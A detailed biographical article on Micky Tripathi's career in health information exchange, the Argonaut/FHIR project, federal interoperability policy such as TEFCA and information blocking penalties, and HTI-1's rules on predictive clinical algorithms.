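# Micky Tripathi: a career in health information exchange, federal health technology policy and medical AI

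## Education, early career and the Massachusetts electronic records pilot, to 2013

Micky Tripathi is a political scientist who has spent most of his career getting American hospitals and doctors' offices to keep medical records on computers and share them. He served as US National Coordinator for Health Information Technology from January 2021 to January 2025, became acting chief AI officer of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2024, and has led AI implementation at Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital system, since 2025. Before these roles, he ran two regional record-sharing projects, one in Indiana and one in Massachusetts.

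An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a clinic or hospital uses to keep its patients' medical records. Many EHRs also check the doctor's work, for instance by warning that a new prescription conflicts with a known allergy. Health information exchange is the electronic sharing of patient records between separate organisations, and the term can also mean an organisation that runs this sharing. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is the HHS office responsible for federal policy on both.

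When Tripathi entered the field, most American doctors worked on paper. The Massachusetts Health Policy Forum (2007) still put EHR use at only 15 to 20 percent of physicians' offices nationally. Paper files go missing, and a doctor who cannot find a test result may order the test again. Software alone fixes only part of this. If the hospital, laboratory and family doctor use systems that cannot exchange data, the patient's history stays scattered among them and the doctor still waits for a fax. Fixing that requires interoperability, the ability of different computer systems to exchange data and use what they receive, which has been Tripathi's main subject for two decades.

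Tripathi came to health information technology from outside medicine and computing. His official ONC biography, *Micky Tripathi*, lists an AB in political science from Vassar College, a Master of Public Policy from Harvard University and a PhD in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before the doctorate he was a Presidential Management Fellow (a federal recruitment program for people with graduate degrees) and a senior operations research analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he received the Secretary of Defense Meritorious Civilian Service Medal. He later became a manager at the Boston Consulting Group, where, according to an earlier biography, This Week Health's *Micky Tripathi*, his clients included nonprofit organizations and biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies.

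### Laboratory results in Indiana

The consultancy lent Tripathi to a new non-profit in Indianapolis, the Indiana Health Information Exchange (IHIE), and he became its founding president and chief executive. BioCrossroads, a life-sciences development group, had set up the exchange in 2004 with five competing health systems, according to IHIE's *About us*. IHIE's technical partner was the Regenstrief Institute, a research organisation affiliated with Indiana University's medical school.

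At first, the exchange only delivered test results to the doctors who had ordered them. According to Dolan's *Setting the pace* (2008), the laboratory entered a result in its own computer, which automatically sent it to the exchange. Within 30 minutes, the exchange put a copy in the doctor's online in-box or, from 2007, directly into the practice's EHR. A warning flag marked abnormal or urgent results, and the report stayed in an archive. Doctors who did not want to join could get results by fax.

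Doctors paid nothing to use the service. Hospitals and laboratories had always covered the cost of delivering results, and they continued to do so under the exchange, which charged hospitals an average of less than 20 cents per transaction. A practice could take part without an EHR, as long as it had a computer to read the in-box. By mid-2008 the service linked more than 40 hospitals and 10,000 physicians and carried over 1.4 million messages a month, when many regional exchanges elsewhere had failed.

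A conference biography, Endeavor's *Micky Tripathi*, credits Tripathi with leading the design and launch of the results service. Dolan already lists Marc Overhage as president and chief executive in September 2004, and Tripathi had moved to Massachusetts by January 2005, so most of the growth came under Overhage.

Indiana succeeded partly because doctors had to do very little. In 2004, a group in Bloomington, Indiana, led by the physician Todd Rowland, had set out to equip local practices with a single interconnected EHR. Rowland found that physicians wanted to adopt such systems in their own time, and the group joined an exchange that did not depend on EHRs. Tripathi's next job was to attempt what the group had given up, with far more money.

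### The Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative

The Massachusetts project began when Governor Mitt Romney asked Allan Goroll of the American College of Physicians how to make outpatient care safer. David Bates, a Harvard physician who helped plan and then evaluate the project, gave this account in a talk for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Evaluation of Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative* (2007). Bates and a colleague wrote a business case for spreading EHRs across the state. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, the state's largest health insurer, then committed $50 million.

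Insurers had a financial reason to pay for doctors' EHRs. A doctor who adopts an EHR buys the software and loses working time learning it, while much of the expected saving, from fewer repeated tests and errors, goes to whoever pays the medical bills. The Massachusetts Health Policy Forum cited an estimate that insurers and other purchasers of care would receive as much as 90 percent of the economic benefit. According to Bates, Blue Cross had looked at similar analyses and concluded that paying for EHRs was in its long-run interest.

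The Collaborative started in September 2004 as a non-profit backed by 34 organisations, including hospitals, insurers, medical societies and consumer groups. Tripathi became chief executive in January 2005 and stayed until 2020, when the health data company Arcadia bought some of its assets. Thirty-five communities applied to take part, and in March 2005 the Collaborative chose three, as Health Business Group's *Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative Selects Three Pilot Communities* reported: Greater Brockton, a large, diverse area south of Boston; Greater Newburyport, near the New Hampshire border; and Northern Berkshire, a rural district around North Adams. The selectors looked for broad local participation, committed local leaders and a mix of patients and practices.

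"We're completely focused on practical solutions," Tripathi told a medical informatics congress, according to MDedge's *Massachusetts Coalition Launches an EHR Project*. The Collaborative paid for everything at first and sent staff into the practices to help. It invited bids from software companies, approved six, and let each community narrow the choice further. Northern Berkshire chose a single product, eClinicalWorks, which made sharing data there much easier. The other two communities allowed several products, which made them a harder test of interoperability. Doctors most often picked the cheapest product even though they were not paying, which surprised Bates, who attributed the choice to ease of use. In North Adams, the project had to wait for a new mobile phone tower on Mount Greylock.

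Heyworth, Zhang and colleagues (2012), including Tripathi, reported in *Physician Satisfaction Following Electronic Health Record Adoption in Three Massachusetts Communities* that 548 physicians, 97.7 percent of those eligible, accepted the offer. Nearly all the practices had working EHRs by March 2008. Bates's team had also surveyed practices across the state in 2005, and 52 percent of those without an EHR did not expect to adopt one in the foreseeable future. The gap suggests that money and hands-on help matter a great deal, although these three communities had competed to take part and were keener than most.

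The Collaborative estimated early on that covering all of Massachusetts in the same way would cost $1 billion, and by 2007 it estimated $500 million for a modified version of the pilot. Large-scale funding came instead from the federal Recovery Act of 2009, which directed roughly $19 billion to EHR adoption nationwide.

### Asking patients first

Once the practices had EHRs, the Collaborative could connect them. Its planners first considered linking the systems directly to one another, then chose a central store of shared records within each community. Central storage made it easier to measure the quality of care, and keeping it local reassured people who disliked the idea of a distant data centre.

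The harder decision was how to get patients' permission. Under an opt-out system the exchange shares everyone's records except those of patients who object, while under opt-in it shares a patient's records only after the patient agrees. Regional planners had considered opt-out, which is simpler to run and usually brings in more people. Simon (2009), in *Patients’ Attitudes Toward Electronic Health Information Exchange*, reported that they changed their minds because of five focus groups in Northern Berkshire, where virtually all the participants said that a system which assumed their consent would be unacceptable. But of 62 people who read a draft consent form, 55 said they would sign it.

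Some participants worried about hackers. Others saw little new in letting doctors see information that they already asked patients about. One woman, whose father's paper chart had gone missing, hoped electronic records would prevent such losses. Participants wanted to receive the materials by post before an appointment and to have someone at the practice answer questions. At a session in a restaurant, several men filled in the draft forms thinking they were the official ones, which suggests that a signature may not show that a person understood what they signed.

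The Collaborative chose an opt-in system. Patients who agreed let community providers share their whole record, except for protected items such as HIV test results and certain psychiatric information. If a patient refused, the doctor's office still kept an EHR, but the exchange did not share it. Project leaders had feared that 80 percent or fewer would agree, leaving too many gaps for the exchange to be much use to doctors. Tripathi, Delano and colleagues (2009) reported in *Engaging Patients For Health Information Exchange* that more than 90 percent agreed. That rate is better evidence than the focus groups, whose members were more educated than their neighbours and were answering a hypothetical question. However, it comes from communities where the Collaborative had put unusual effort into explaining the system.

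### What the pilot achieved

Adler-Milstein, Salzberg and Franz (2013) conducted the most careful test of whether the EHRs saved money. They compared the three pilot communities with six similar ones that had applied unsuccessfully, using commercial insurance claims from January 2005 to June 2009 for 47,979 pilot patients and 130,603 controls. They tested whether growth in monthly costs slowed more in the pilot communities than in the controls after the EHRs arrived.

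The pilot had no statistically significant effect on total cost. The estimate leaned towards savings, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a saving of $21.95 per insured member per month to an extra cost of $1.53. The result was clearer for ambulatory care, meaning care without a hospital stay. Its cost grew 0.35 percentage points a month more slowly in the pilot communities than in the controls, and the researchers projected a saving of $4.69 per member per month, or 3.10 percent of total cost. About a third of that saving came from radiology.

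These savings exclude the cost of adopting the EHRs. The selectors also chose the pilot communities partly for strong local leadership, not at random, and that leadership might have held down costs even without the new software. Using losing applicants as controls reduces this problem, since they had also wanted to take part, but does not remove it. The pilot practices also had free software and extra support, and Adler-Milstein and colleagues warned that their results might be a best case. The Collaborative was the study's primary funder.

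The saving looked less dependable in a companion study of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which used the same three communities and six matched controls. According to Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Adoption Doesn’t Automatically Impact Short-Term Costs, Study Finds* (2013), EHRs affected ambulatory costs in two of the three communities. In one, costs grew more slowly than in its controls, but in the other the controls did better. The researchers concluded that EHRs can raise or lower costs depending on how and where doctors use them, and suggested that savings might be larger where a strong exchange connects the systems.

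Adler-Milstein's team also studied 49 of the pilot practices and found an average loss of $43,743 per physician over five years, according to the University of Michigan's *Doctors who adopt electronic health records may lose money*. Only 27 percent of the practices came out ahead. Those that lost money had typically not made other changes to raise revenue or cut costs, such as ending spending on services the EHR had made unnecessary. A federal incentive of $44,000 per physician was by then available, but the researchers thought it might not prevent losses, especially in small practices. Together with the insurance study, these findings support the reasoning that had brought Blue Cross in, which was that insurers stood to gain from EHRs while many doctors would lose money unless somebody else paid.

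Doctors' satisfaction did not rise after adoption either. Heyworth and colleagues surveyed the pilot's physicians in 2005, before the EHRs, and again in 2009, and 163 answered both times. The share who were "very satisfied" with their practice situation fell from 26.4 to 23.9 percent, a difference of four people. The share who were at least satisfied fell much further, from 92 to 75 percent. But the question was about the practice as a whole, and between the surveys Massachusetts overhauled its health insurance system and the economy went into recession. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the software.

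In the same survey, 16.6 percent of the physicians said they would rather go back to paper than keep using the EHR, and a third had found the changeover very difficult. Those who had an easier time were much more likely to be very satisfied in 2009, which gives some support to the Collaborative's decision to spend money on people as well as software.

### The stolen laptop

The Collaborative's original funding was due to last until July 2008. By 2011 it was earning money by helping practices install EHRs. That spring, a thief stole a laptop that one of its staff had left in a parked car over lunch. Tripathi described what followed in unusual detail in *First-Hand Experience with a Patient Data Security Breach* (Tripathi, 2011).

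The laptop should have held almost no patient data. But when a practice moved to a new EHR, the new system always rejected some of the old patient entries, and staff copied these onto their laptops to fix after hours. The Collaborative's recent backup of the laptop contained information on 14,314 people from 18 practices. Paper appointment schedules covering another 161 patients brought the total to 14,475 records. The files were password-protected but not encrypted. Company policy had required encryption since April 2010, but the Collaborative was still looking for software to encrypt whole disks. If the files had been encrypted, the theft would not have legally counted as a breach.

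Under the draft federal rules then in force, the practice had to notify patients of a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm". If more than 500 people were affected, the practice also had to notify the news media and appear on a public federal website. Tripathi had expected the law to define significant risk but found that it left the judgment largely to him and his lawyers. Some entries in the files gave only a name, and others only an obsolete record number and an insurance number. His team found 30 combinations of data and, for all of them, considered a person at significant risk if the files held their name together with either a Social Security number or a date of birth.

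Exactly 1,000 people met the test. They came from seven practices, all of which had to report the breach to state and federal authorities. Only one passed the 500-person threshold for public notice. The test is a sensible guard against identity theft but less obviously suited to reputational harm, since a name beside an appointment with a particular doctor would not have counted. The organisation at fault also set the test itself, which cut the number of people to notify by more than nine-tenths. Tripathi was open about this, and called the exercise "much more art than science". Federal investigators later found the most exposed practice in "substantial compliance" and closed the case about seven months after the theft.

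Tripathi was more troubled by the question of who had to answer for the mistake. The practices were legally responsible for their patients' data, but they had no direct contract with the Collaborative, which had been hired by the physicians' network they belonged to. Federal law made the practices responsible for notifying patients, however badly a contractor had behaved. It was also unclear whether the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the privacy rules, had authority over a contractor the practices had not hired directly. Draft regulations said it did, but the statute did not specifically say so. Tripathi called this a "huge gap" and argued that the office should be able to follow a data spill as far down the chain of contractors as necessary. The Collaborative wrote and mailed the notification letters on the practices' behalf and paid for credit monitoring, which 88 people accepted.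 Most of the 18 patients who telephoned wanted to know whether the letter was a scam.

The Collaborative was not fined. McCann's *Health IT guru reflects back on data breach and the right way* reports a later talk in which Tripathi put the total cost at $228,808, most of it legal fees. He thought the penalty was out of proportion to the likely harm from a random theft. He called the missing encryption "a big miss from a management perspective". He held the employee partly to blame, but also the company, up to and including himself, and the employee kept the job.

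Tripathi advised managers to find out how front-line staff really handle patient data, and to give them tools that let them work both quickly and safely. Managers should assume that every portable device holds sensitive information, whatever the vendor says, and encrypt it. Practices should have contractors state in writing what data they will need and how they will handle it. After a breach, a contractor should tell its client at once and keep a daily log. He also admitted that without the recent backup, the company could have persuaded itself, more or less honestly, that the laptop held only harmless error logs, and reported nothing but a theft.

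## The Argonaut Project and private-sector work, 2014 to 2020

By 2014, federal incentives had put EHRs into hospitals and practices across the country, but most of these systems still exchanged little data. The incentive programme, Meaningful Use, paid doctors and hospitals to use records software that had passed ONC's certification programme. It raised its requirements in stages, and Stage 1 focused mainly on EHR adoption.

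JASON, an independent group of scientists that has advised the US government since 1959, studied the results for AHRQ. It completed its report in November 2013, and HHS released it the following April. *A Robust Health Data Infrastructure* (White 2014) summarised the findings for AHRQ. JASON blamed the lack of an overall software architecture, an agreed design for how the parts of a national system fit together, and wanted ONC to define one within 12 months. It also wanted EHR vendors to be required to publish application programming interfaces (APIs), which give one program a defined way to request data from another.

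### The JASON Task Force

ONC's advisory committees on policy and standards formed a joint task force to respond. Tripathi chaired it with David McCallie of Cerner, a large EHR vendor. After eight calls and two public hearings, the task force set out its conclusions in the *JASON Report Task Force Final Report*, dated 15 October 2014.

The task force strongly agreed that nationwide exchange should be based on open APIs, but it disagreed with JASON about how to achieve this. JASON had done its research months before Stage 2 of Meaningful Use, which pushed interoperability much harder, and the task force thought JASON had underrated recent progress. JASON also wanted to move data out of "legacy" systems and eventually replace them. The task force thought it was enough to add a standard API to existing systems, whatever software they used internally.

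JASON had set tight deadlines without studying the legal, business and policy barriers, which the task force considered harder than the technical ones. Tripathi had reason to agree, since patient consent had been a harder question than data storage in the Massachusetts pilot. The task force also preferred market pressure to regulation, arguing that demand for shared data was growing quickly because new payment contracts rewarded hospitals for managing patients' health across providers.

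The task force mainly recommended that the government narrow Stage 3 of Meaningful Use to focus on interoperability and include a "Public API" in certification. "Public" meant that the specifications were open, that independent testers checked each product against them, and that outside developers could get access on fair terms, not that anybody could read the records. The best candidate was Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from the body HL7 for exchanging health data through web-style APIs. FHIR was not ready for large-scale use, so the task force urged ONC to hire a standards body or industry consortium to finish a first version quickly. Vendors could use it alongside older standards, and Stage 3 might have to be delayed.

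The task force wanted to link existing exchange networks rather than build a single national system. The networks would keep their own rules and connect through a small set of common standards, much as the internet connects different computer networks. Under its plan, the government would publish data on progress and require its own health agencies, such as the Veterans Administration, to adopt the APIs. The government would consider regulating the networks directly only if the market failed to coordinate them.

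These conclusions suited the companies that sold existing systems, one of which employed McCallie. But the task force also included a Florida state legislator and Josh Mandel of Boston Children's Hospital, who was helping outside developers build apps for EHRs. And its plan asked vendors to open their systems to such developers, some of whom might compete with them.

### Rival vendors work together

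HL7 announced the Argonaut Project on 4 December 2014 to carry out the technical part of this plan. *Epic, Cerner, others join HL7 project* (Miliard, 2014) listed 11 participants, including the rival EHR vendors Epic, Cerner, Meditech, athenahealth and McKesson, and hospital systems such as Mayo Clinic and Intermountain Healthcare. The vendors and several of the hospital systems agreed to pay for the work. Tripathi committed the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative to managing the project.

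The Argonaut Project's name was a joke about JASON. John Halamka, chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said the idea came up at a Greek restaurant in Washington. "We could go on a voyage and slay monsters," he said in a webinar, according to Healthcare Innovation. The initial plan was limited to one specification for requesting individual pieces of data, another for retrieving documents, and a security guide.

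At the launch, Tripathi said that private industry could now "play the lead role in rationalizing and modernizing nationwide healthcare interoperability". In an interview for Miliard's (2017) *Argonaut Project building on success with FHIR implementation guide*, he called the project "completely private sector initiated and funded, not an ONC edict".

The private sector funded and carried out the Argonaut Project, but the federal government helped shape it. The list of data to be shared came from the Meaningful Use rules, and the project drew on earlier FHIR specifications that ONC had sponsored. Vendors also had a strong reason to finish because they needed federal certification. Tripathi expected the first real use of FHIR to centre on what Meaningful Use required.

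### How an app requests a laboratory result

FHIR began as a side project of Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer, before HL7 adopted it and released a first draft in 2012. It divides a medical record into small standard units called resources. A patient's name and date of birth go in a Patient resource, for example, and a laboratory result goes in an Observation resource.

Suppose a patient wants a phone app to chart her blood glucose from a hospital's test results. The app's developer first registers it with the hospital's authorisation server, which controls what each app may see. When the patient connects the app, it sends her to the hospital's login page, where she signs in and agrees to share her results. The server then issues the app a token, a temporary digital pass. This procedure, which follows a general web standard called OAuth 2.0, means the app never handles her hospital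 password.

The app then sends the token to the hospital's API with a request. The Argonaut Project's *Argonaut Data Query Implementation Guide Version 1.0.0* gives this example, without the server's address:

`Observation?patient=1134281&code=2339-0`

The first number identifies the patient. The second is the code for blood glucose in LOINC, a widely used catalogue of laboratory tests. If the token is valid and covers this kind of data, the server returns every matching result as an Observation. Each must include its status (such as preliminary or final), the patient, the type of test, and the value with a standard unit. If there is no value, the hospital must normally give a reason. It should also supply the date and the normal range where available. Because every hospital labels these fields the same way, the app can plot the numbers without a person reading or retyping them.

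At the time, most exchange between EHRs used whole documents in the C-CDA format. Although these documents contain structured data, a program that needs one fact has to retrieve the whole document and find the fact inside it. Tripathi told Miliard that the C-CDA was "the only show in town", even for someone who wanted to look up a single allergy. He thought documents still suited some purposes, but he expected outside developers to stay away from healthcare if they had to work with them. He recalled in Healthcare Innovation's *At iHT2-Cleveland, Micky Tripathi Offers a Nuanced View of FHIR* (2016) that a man at a Silicon Valley conference had downloaded a guide of more than 1,000 pages on document exchange and compared it to hieroglyphics.

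### From an industry guide to a federal rule

FHIR is a broad standard that leaves many choices open, so two vendors can both follow it and still be unable to interpret each other's data. The Argonaut Project therefore specified a narrower version for common American needs. According to Healthcare IT Today's *Schlag and Froth*, the aim was to cover the most common 90 percent of cases. For instance, Argonaut would recommend one way of taking blood pressure, where a full standard might allow for every way.

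The members tested their specifications against each other's systems in two-week sprints that grew progressively harder. Health Data Management's *Argonaut Interoperability Project Focuses on Testing* counted 50 to 60 member organisations, with Cerner and Epic among the most active testers. The project was supposed to finish in about a year, but FHIR took longer than expected to stabilise, and the vendors found the collaboration useful enough to extend it.

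In February 2017, the project published its Data and Document Query guide. Tripathi compared existing standards to ingredients and the guide to a cookbook. The guide covered the 21 items in ONC's Common Clinical Data Set, including medications, allergies, laboratory results and immunisations. For each item, it specified the FHIR resource and codes to use, the required fields and the searches a server had to support. The document half of the guide let an app search for a patient's existing documents and get a link to each, so hospitals could keep using C-CDA where it worked.

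Major vendors built their APIs on the guide, and Apple used the same specifications for the iPhone's health records feature. In February 2019, ONC proposed adding the guide to its certification rules. Healthcare Innovation's *FHIR Had A Good HIMSS* (2019) reported the government's estimate that 87 percent of hospitals and 57 percent of clinicians used a developer with a FHIR API. Only about 32 percent of certified developers had one, so the high coverage came from a few large companies. The estimate was based on what developers offered and did not measure how many hospitals had turned the API on or how many patients had used it.

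ONC's 2020 final rule adopted a newer version of Argonaut's work. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had required developers of certified health IT to publish APIs that others could use "without special effort". ONC (2020) required these APIs to use FHIR Release 4 and a guide called US Core, and to let patients withdraw an app's access. According to HL7, some of US Core's requirements came from the Argonaut pilots. Nearly all of Argonaut's data specifications, including the one for laboratory results, have a direct successor in US Core. In November 2020 ONC extended some of the rule's deadlines because of the pandemic, so much of its implementation fell to Tripathi, the next National Coordinator.

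### Doubts about FHIR and Argonaut

Argonaut gave considerable influence to EHR vendors, whose business practices JASON had named as an obstacle to interoperability. Grieve said in 2015 that "Argonaut has members driving the process", but he presented this as a strength and invited anyone to join the testing. Tripathi argued that vendors had their own reasons to open their systems, because customers wanted more apps than Epic or Cerner could build and young doctors were writing their own. The project also published its guides for anyone to use, which addressed the worry that vendors would keep the results to themselves, but members still largely chose what to work on.

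Apps could read data from an EHR but generally could not write to it. The task force had recommended both, and Halamka hoped for both when Argonaut began. Healthcare Innovation reported that the apps Mandel demonstrated in April 2015 were read-only because writing to the record was more complex. A faulty app that can write to the record is also riskier than one that only reads, because its errors can reach every doctor who opens the record, not only the app's user. Still, the restriction made apps less useful, since a patient could not use one to add home glucose readings to the hospital's record. Argonaut considered a limited write function in 2019, but ONC's 2020 requirement covered only reading.

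Some FHIR supporters worried that the government would require it too soon. In February 2015, Halamka warned regulators not to force immature standards into Stage 3. "This is edgy stuff, so we have to learn what works and what doesn't," he said. At a conference in April 2016, Tripathi called FHIR "a very nascent, primitive standard" and said there was a lot of hype around it. ONC's 2015 certification criteria required an API but not FHIR. ONC made FHIR compulsory only in 2020, after several years of testing and commercial use. The delay largely addressed Halamka's concern, although patients waited longer for a common standard.

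Tripathi put more weight on legal and business problems that no technical standard could solve. He pointed out that anyone could download the specification for Uber's API, but connecting to Uber's network still required a contract. Federal medical privacy law (HIPAA) did not cover an app that a patient had authorised, so a company could receive sensitive records without a hospital's legal duties. He also cited Direct, an earlier standard for sending records securely. The government had promoted it before the market had working arrangements for its use, which took nearly four years to develop.

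These problems bear directly on information blocking, which the Cures Act prohibited. Information blocking means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, though the law allows exceptions. In the 2016 interview, Tripathi said that Partners HealthCare might want to vet apps to protect its patients, while Mayo Clinic had intellectual property to protect because it sold its clinical pathways (standard plans for treating particular conditions). Federal officials had told providers that they were not responsible for the security of data once patients had it, but he said providers remained concerned. A regulator therefore has to determine whether a hospital that refuses to connect an app is taking a sensible precaution or keeping data from a competitor. Shortly before his appointment, Tripathi discussed information blocking on David Harlow's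 radio show, including whether federal rules went far enough to make health data available and usable.

### Arcadia and the end of the Collaborative

On 30 April 2020, Arcadia (2020) announced that it had bought selected assets of the Collaborative, including technology and significant customer accounts. Tripathi joined Arcadia as chief alliance officer. The company relies on data from insurance claims and other companies' EHR software, which it analyses for healthcare organisations whose contracts tie part of their pay to their patients' costs and results. In Healthcare Innovation's *Arcadia Adds Tripathi, Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative Assets* (2020), Arcadia's chief executive, Sean Carroll, described the service as "telling them exactly what to do with their populations" to succeed under these contracts.

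The Collaborative closed after Tripathi entered government. Healthcare Innovation's *Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative Winds Down Operations* reported in July 2021 that the Collaborative had dissolved and given its remaining assets to six Massachusetts charities. Athol Memorial Hospital planned to use its grant for remote diagnosis in rural schools. Another recipient, the Massachusetts Health Data Consortium, planned a prototype for using the EHR to request insurers' approval of treatment.

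Before his appointment in January 2021, Tripathi served on the boards of several organisations with a stake in federal health data policy. Health IT Answers (2021) listed HL7 and its FHIR Foundation; the Sequoia Project and the CommonWell Health Alliance, which both work on nationwide record exchange; and the CARIN Alliance, which promotes patients' access to their data. He was also a director of the health technology company Datica and an executive adviser to the investment firm LRV Health.

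Health IT Answers welcomed Tripathi's appointment as continuing ONC's history of choosing industry leaders who knew the field. Farzad Mostashari, a former National Coordinator, praised Tripathi's understanding of technology, policy and how medical practices work. His experience also tied him to organisations that ONC's decisions would affect. HL7 published the standard that ONC had just made compulsory, and CommonWell had built Argonaut's specifications into its network. Arcadia, his most recent employer, stood to gain from rules that made it easier to extract data from EHRs.

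## National Coordinator: record sharing and algorithm transparency, 2021 to mid-2024

The Biden administration named Tripathi National Coordinator on its first day, 20 January 2021. Miliard reported in *Micky Tripathi named by Biden administration to lead ONC* that he succeeded Don Rucker, a physician who had spent almost four years turning the Cures Act into regulations. Tripathi inherited the previous administration's rules and deadlines. The main ones, according to EHRIntelligence's *Micky Tripathi Named New National Coordinator for Health IT*, were a ban on information blocking that would apply from 5 April 2021 and a deadline of 31 December 2022 for developers of certified health IT to provide the new APIs. The Act also required ONC to support a national framework for connecting health data networks, but the framework had not yet carried any records.

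In the June 2021 podcast *The new priorities for health IT*, Tripathi discussed EHR interoperability and ONC's role in the COVID-19 response. Becker's Hospital Review's *Micky Tripathi Discusses Role as National Coordinator for Health IT* (2023) also lists health equity and patients' access to their own records among his topics. The Becker's list comes from an AI-generated summary that gets the date of his appointment wrong, but the list is consistent with ONC's work.

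ONC's main regulation of the period was *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HHS, 2024), known as HTI-1. It added items such as a patient's social circumstances to the minimum set of data that certified EHRs must be able to share, and it set standards for electronically reporting cases of disease to public health agencies. It also required developers to report how people use certain features of their software. The government's 2019 estimate of FHIR coverage had not measured such use.

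### How TEFCA connects networks

The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a federal set of rules and contracts linking health data networks nationwide. Like the plan that Tripathi's task force proposed in 2014, it joins existing networks and leaves the records where they are. Its main advantage is legal, because each network signs the same agreement instead of negotiating one with every other network. Ten networks negotiating separately would need 45 agreements to connect every pair.

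The networks at the top are called Qualified Health Information Networks. ONC designates them, and the Sequoia Project, a non-profit, runs the scheme from day to day under a federal contract. Tripathi had sat on Sequoia's board, but ONC chose the organisation in 2019, before he joined ONC. Each designated network connects "participants", which may in turn connect "subparticipants", according to *TEFCA Updates* (2026) from ASTP/ONC, the name ONC adopted in July 2024. Both accept the same terms. A participant might be a hospital system, and a subparticipant a small practice that uses the hospital's connection.

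Suppose a woman from Boston falls ill in Phoenix and cannot remember which heart drugs she takes. The emergency doctor asks the hospital's EHR to look for outside records, and the search then runs as follows:

1. The EHR sends the woman's name, date of birth, address and other identifying details to the hospital's network, with a code stating that the purpose is treatment.
2. That network passes the request to the other designated networks.
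3. Each network checks whether any of its members has a matching patient. The United States has no universal patient number, so the match depends on the personal details. The network serving her Boston clinic replies that it has found her.
4. The Phoenix hospital asks for a list of her documents, chooses the ones it needs, and receives copies along the same route.

The doctor does not need to know where the woman has been treated before. This is the main difference from the phone app described earlier, whose user has to pick a hospital and log in. But a misspelt name or an old address can hide a record, and at launch the networks exchanged only whole documents. A second version of the Common Agreement, in April 2024, allowed exchange through FHIR.

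### Slow growth, then a surge

ONC and Sequoia published the first Common Agreement in January 2022. Exchange began in December 2023, seven years after Congress passed the Cures Act, with five designated networks. Two more joined in February 2024, including one run by CommonWell, on whose board Tripathi had also served.

TEFCA, the national network, was still very small when Tripathi left office in January 2025. ASTP/ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026) reports a total of approximately 10 million documents exchanged before 2025, or about 800,000 a month for the whole country. The Indiana exchange alone had carried more than that in 2008, although it delivered routine test results, while TEFCA answers requests for a patient's history.

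It then grew quickly, to 464 million documents by the end of 2025. HHS's *ONC Strengthens TEFCA One Billion Health Records Exchanged* gives the latest figure, more than 1 billion records. Paubox's *HHS adds oversight contractor after litigation over patient record misuse* (2026) dates that announcement to 26 June 2026. HHS credited the leadership of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since 2025, and said the growth from 10 million took "less than one year". But ASTP/ONC's *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026) dates the 10 million to January 2025, about 17 months before the announcement. Nearly all the traffic came after Tripathi's term, over a network that his office had launched. The totals do not show how many documents clinicians opened, or how many would have travelled over older networks anyway.

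Critics complained about TEFCA's slow uptake and narrow range of uses. Joining was voluntary, and hospitals that already exchanged records through CommonWell or a similar network had little reason to hurry. The rules allowed requests for several purposes, including payment and public health. At first, however, members had to answer only requests made for treatment or by patients seeking their own records, so they could leave requests from insurers and health departments unanswered.

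There was a case for requiring answers only to treatment requests at first, because a hospital on such a network sends records to organisations it has never dealt with and has to trust the purpose they state. But that rule gives a company that wants records for some other reason a motive to claim it is treating the patient. According to Paubox, several lawsuits have since alleged that some participants took patient data for purposes other than treatment, and regulators were moving to add auditing capacity. Requiring answers for more purposes would weaken the motive to lie, but it would also send more records to organisations that do not treat the patient.

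### Penalties for information blocking

TEFCA makes sharing easier for organisations that want to share. The information blocking rules, which address unwillingness to share, apply to healthcare providers, developers of certified health IT, and health information networks and exchanges. An insurer, or a software company with no certified product, is not covered unless it also fits one of these descriptions.

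The ban on information blocking took effect in April 2021, but the HHS inspector general, who investigates complaints, did not begin enforcing fines until September 2023. The Cures Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers, networks and exchanges. ONC has a separate power over developers because avoiding information blocking is a condition of certification.

Penalties for providers took longer still, because Congress had not set a fine for them. It told HHS to use its existing powers to impose "appropriate disincentives", and HHS settled on these in June 2024. A hospital that has committed information blocking loses three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. A doctor who has done so scores zero on the interoperability part of Medicare's main quality-payment scheme, which can reduce later payments. Medicare can also bar providers for at least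 a year from its Shared Savings Program, which rewards groups of providers for keeping costs down.

The law also defines the offence more leniently for providers. A developer or exchange is liable if it should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access to records, but a provider is liable only if it knew that the practice was unreasonable. A hospital that rejects an app out of sincere but mistaken concern for patients' privacy may therefore have done nothing unlawful. This partly addresses the difficulty Tripathi had raised in 2016 about hospitals that wanted to vet apps, but it also makes a case against a hospital hard to prove.

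One of HTI-1's changes to the exceptions lets a hospital refuse, in most cases, an outside company that wants to alter its records rather than just read them. Another lets two TEFCA members handle many requests through TEFCA alone, which gave other organisations a reason to join.

Critics usually complain that little enforcement followed. ONC received hundreds of reports of suspected blocking, but HHS announced no fine or disincentive while Tripathi was in office. This was partly because the fines were in force for only the last 16 months of his term and the disincentives for less than six. The inspector general, rather than Tripathi, was also responsible for the investigations. Still, more than eight years after Congress passed the law, a company deciding whether to open its systems had seen no competitor punished for keeping them closed.

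### Which algorithms HTI-1 covers

Since 2010, certified EHRs have had to offer decision support, such as warnings about drug interactions. ONC later required them to show the source of that advice, for instance by citing a clinical guideline, but there is no guideline to cite when the advice comes from a model trained on millions of old records. In April 2023, ONC proposed a remedy in HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), and HHS (2023) announced the final rule on 13 December.

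Under HTI-1, such a model is a predictive decision support intervention, meaning software that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis that supports decision-making. Whether software qualifies depends more on how it was built than on its subject. A readmission score called LACE+ probably qualifies because its makers fitted it to patient data. A language model that drafts clinical notes can also qualify, as can a tool that learns which staff member should receive a patient's message. A body mass index calculator does not qualify, and the SOFA score for organ failure probably does not either, because experts agreed on its rules.

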